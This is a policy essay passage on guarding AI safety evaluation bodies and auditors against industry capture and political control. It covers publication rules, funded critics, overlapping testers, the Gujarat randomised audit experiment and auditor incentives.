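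A safety body could promise a report on every model it tests, due within, say, 30 days of the model's release. A national body could also copy the rules that Kalkar and colleagues propose for private evaluations. Every evaluation would produce a public statement with fixed headings for the test's scope, overall result and limitations, while the company and the body supervising the evaluators would get the full findings. Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence, so a company couldn't earn a clean report by withholding information.

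Officials must be able to remove details that would help an attacker, but they can misuse this power to delay a report. In October 2019 the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, for clearance. He didn't clear it until after the December election, and the public first saw it in July 2020. A safety body's rules could give security officials 14 days to ask for cuts, and require the body to publish the report if they miss the deadline and to mark every cut in the text.

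The main drawback of a publication timetable may be reduced access, because a developer that knows a report will follow may prefer not to submit its model. But the developer also gains less by punishing testers who had no choice about publishing. A timetable should therefore work well where the law guarantees access, but its effect is harder to predict under voluntary agreements. UK AISI could find out by asking for a timetable when it next renews its agreements, and the public would learn something from a developer's refusal.

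### Outside scientists and a funded critic

Outside reviewers can tell a safety body that its methods are outdated or its reports are overstated. They can also check the testers. Some forensic laboratories slip samples with known answers into an examiner's ordinary work, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. A safety body could give its testers a model with a planted flaw and see whether the flaw reached the final report.

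Review can also protect good work. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is jointly funded by the US government and the motor industry, and keeps its sponsors away from the committees that judge the research. When industry groups attacked two studies linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute commissioned a reanalysis, which largely confirmed the results in 2000. This was more convincing because car makers had helped to pay for the reanalysis.

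A government can defeat outside review by choosing the reviewers. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. That December, the CDC changed its hepatitis B advice after a vote by the people he appointed. Fixed terms and nominations by scientific academies would make this harder.

In AI, the reviewers might share the testers' blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and think alike about risk. A panel drawn from those circles would improve a body's existing tests but probably wouldn't ask why the body ignores other risks.

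In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed guarding against capture by giving a public-interest group a formal place beside the regulator and the company, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. A company would then have to capture both the regulator and the group. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew too friendly with the company might lose it. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that a zealous group could wreck useful cooperation between the regulator and the company.

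There is some evidence that a funded critic can get results. Florida pays an Office of Public Counsel to represent utility customers. The economist Stephen Littlechild found in 2009 that settlements the office negotiated accounted for about three-quarters of the reductions in utility rates over several decades. But nearly all utility customers want lower bills, whereas the public has no single interest in AI. A critic concerned with discrimination would want different tests from one worried about biological weapons.

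UK AISI brings no cases to court, so a British version would mainly give its members access to the institute's results and the right to comment publicly. Five members on the institute's top salary would cost £725,000 a year, about 1 per cent of its budget. They would need security clearance, which would limit what they could say. Ministers could also appoint a group that is unlikely to criticise the institute, or stop paying one that does, so the money should come from the same protected source as the institute's budget.

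### Several bodies testing one model

If British, American and Singaporean testers all examine a model and only two publish, people will ask why the third didn't. Similar pressure arose in aviation after the second 737 MAX crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, and the EU followed the next day. The FAA at first insisted that the plane was airworthy, then grounded it on 13 March. The other authorities' decisions made the FAA's position very hard to defend, though they didn't prove that Boeing had captured the agency.

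Whether overlap improves honesty depends on who chooses the testers. In *Competition and Bias*, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk (2010) found that when brokerage mergers left fewer analysts covering a company, the remaining forecasts became more optimistic, especially where few analysts had covered the company to begin with. By contrast, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well as a third agency gained business from the two leaders. Companies choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, whereas analysts can write about a company without being hired by it. Adding testers could therefore make AI reports more lenient if each developer can choose its own.

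Shared access is the other weakness. Suppose three bodies each have a 30 per cent chance of staying silent about a serious flaw. If their reasons are independent, all three will be silent 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that an American order cuts off all three, and each body's overall chance of silence is still 30 per cent, all three will be silent just over 20 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth body subject to the same order would hardly help.

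Overlap between safety bodies therefore protects the public best when they get access to models in different ways, for example when one has a voluntary agreement and another, like the EU AI Office, has a legal right. All of them can also test a model once it is on sale. Testing then is too late to prevent the release, and the developer's filters will be on, but the bodies don't need anyone's permission.

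Overlap also requires more staff. Three national teams working on biological weapons would compete for the same few specialists, and the developer's engineers would have to help each team in turn. The bodies could save much of this effort by dividing up the tests and having another country repeat a random fifth of them. They would lose the benefit of repeating tests if they all used the same tools, because a fault in the shared software could make them all miss the same problem.

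### Private auditors

Private firms can pay specialists more than governments do and hire them faster. But Stein and colleagues warn that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will choose them again. Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits, security audits and tests of a model's outward behaviour mostly to private firms under public supervision. They would involve public bodies directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings.

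In September 2026 California passed a law to recognise independent verification organisations, the kind of licensed private auditor that the draft Great American AI Act would also use. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a state agency can designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

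Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo a yearly outside audit of how they assess catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, though the law doesn't name an authority to approve them. The independence requirement might exclude an auditor that owns shares in a developer but still allow one that depends on the developer's fees.

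Connecticut can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems in a pilot, and a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient report more valuable to them. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

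The White House accord, which six technology companies signed in September, is a single page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since promised minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from strict entry rules, but others have noticed similar gaps. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no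 single testing method.

The companies are supposed to fill some of these gaps by meeting regularly to set standards, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. These evaluators could see how a model develops instead of getting a finished version for a few days. But Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already begun over what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues propose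 barring AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

Working inside a developer every day also makes cultural capture more likely. Psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this involvement fully explained auditors' leniency, changing who pays them would make little difference. An experiment in India tested that prediction.

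### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

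*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system had largely broken down. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half the factories under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and left the other half under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

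- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

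To measure honesty under the old rules, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of those factories late in the second year. The auditors didn't know about these visits.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the standard.

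The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly where the factory had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, the factories' average pollution was also lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest factories improved most. They had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

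The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. False reporting also continued under the new rules. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings. The audit fee was almost twice the usual price, not counting the cost of repeat readings. The money came from a fund raised for the study, so a permanent scheme would need a levy or public money.

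### What the AI schemes copy

The table compares the AI schemes with Gujarat. Entries marked "presumably" for California, Illinois and the embedded evaluators are inferences, because Kalkar and colleagues describe no public body that would choose or pay the auditor in these schemes. A dash means that no work named in this section settles the point.

| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | Independent repeat tests |
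|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Yes | Factory | Factory | Factory, by hiring another; regulator, for false reports | No |
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Regulator, not the factory | 20% of readings |
| California | No | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | — | — |
| Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | — | — |
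| White House accord | No | Developer | Developer | Presumably the developer | None announced |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Developer | Developer, if it commissions the work | Presumably the developer, by ending access | None announced |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | For high-risk uses | Separate fund administrator | Compulsory industry fund | Supervising body, by withdrawing approval | Yes, from a protected reserve |

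The AI schemes mostly resemble Gujarat's rules before the experiment, in that they require qualified auditors but leave the developer in charge of the contract. Illinois makes the audit compulsory, but Gujarat did too, and the result was years of false reports.

AI audits would be easier to repeat than factory pollution audits in one respect, because a developer can save the exact version of a model for a second team to test, while a factory's pollution changes from day to day. Deciding what counts as a correct result is harder, because AI has no equivalent of a legal limit for particles, and two competent teams may find different flaws. Deliberately planting a flaw in the model would provide a known answer against which to check each team's results.

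Random assignment would also be weaker in AI, because only a few firms could test a frontier model for dangerous skills, whereas 42 firms did audits in the experiment's first year. If there were only three auditors, a developer would expect to meet each of them again soon and might still try to win their favour, but it couldn't reward a lenient one with next year's contract.

In a mathematical model from *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), paying auditors by the number of flaws they catch fails to keep companies careful. Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how careful to be. A good auditor makes them careful, so it finds few flaws and earns little. Auditors therefore stop paying for good tools, and the companies relax. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors whether or not they find flaws, unless the government finds that they missed something they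 should have caught.

A simplified version shows what this requires of the government. Suppose careful work costs an auditor 1 more than careless work, the fee is g, and the government discovers a share q of the flaws that auditors miss. A careful auditor earns g − 1. A careless one, whose client takes advantage and hides a flaw, earns g only if nobody finds out, or g × (1 − q) on average. Careful work pays if

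g × q > 1

Any fee above 1 is enough if the government discovers every miss, but the fee has to exceed 5 if it discovers only one in five. A government that can't test models itself will discover few misses, so it will have to overpay its private auditors or accept careless work. Private auditors can add to a national safety body's work, but someone competent still has to check them.

Even honest audits may not make models safer. Gujarat's factories cut pollution because a regulator that could impose real penalties read the audit reports. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the developer's board. The committee may be able to stop a reckless manager, but it still has to weigh safety against the company's profits.

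### How the safeguards conflict

The last column of the table gives the main way round each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Industry capture | Political control | Loss of staff | Outdated tests | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year budget | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Helps | Redirect the work and leave the money alone |
| Industry levy | Can worsen | Helps | Helps | Helps | Lobby over the fee, or decline to collect it |
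| Cooling-off period | Helps | Little effect | Worsens | Can worsen | Hire through a consultancy |
| Equity rules | Helps | Little effect | Worsens | Can worsen | Promise shares later |
| Publication timetable | Helps | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Cut or delay reports for "security" |
| Outside scientific review | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Choose friendly reviewers |
| Funded public-interest group | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Little effect | Choose or defund the group |
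| Overlapping national testers | Helps | Helps | Can worsen | Helps | Cut off their shared access |
| Private auditors chosen by developers | Worsens | Helps | Can worsen | Helps | Shop for a lenient auditor |
| Private auditors assigned and paid centrally | Helps | Helps | Can worsen | Helps | Influence whoever assigns them |

Safeguards that protect a safety body from ministers also protect it from voters. If a government wins an election promising more work on fraud and less on biological weapons, it has a right to change the body's priorities, but guaranteed funding and fixed terms would make that harder. The Bank of England is a partial model for solving this problem. Each year the chancellor sets its inflation target in a public letter, and the Bank decides what interest rate will meet it. Ministers could likewise choose in public which risks a safety body studies and have no say over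 what it reports. A minister who expects an awkward result could still cancel the study in advance, but the public letter would at least show the cancellation.

Rules against conflicts of interest can worsen the shortage of testers. A two-year ban on working for developers might deter the applicants a body most needs, and the remaining staff might then rely on developers to explain how their models work. Law and Long's findings suggest that this risk is real. Six months' paid leave for most testers and a longer ban for the few who approve reports would reduce it.

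Private auditing adds to the staff shortage. If the accord creates well-paid jobs at auditing firms, those firms will recruit from UK AISI and the US centre, because hardly anyone else has done the work. The public bodies could then lose the people they need to check the firms.
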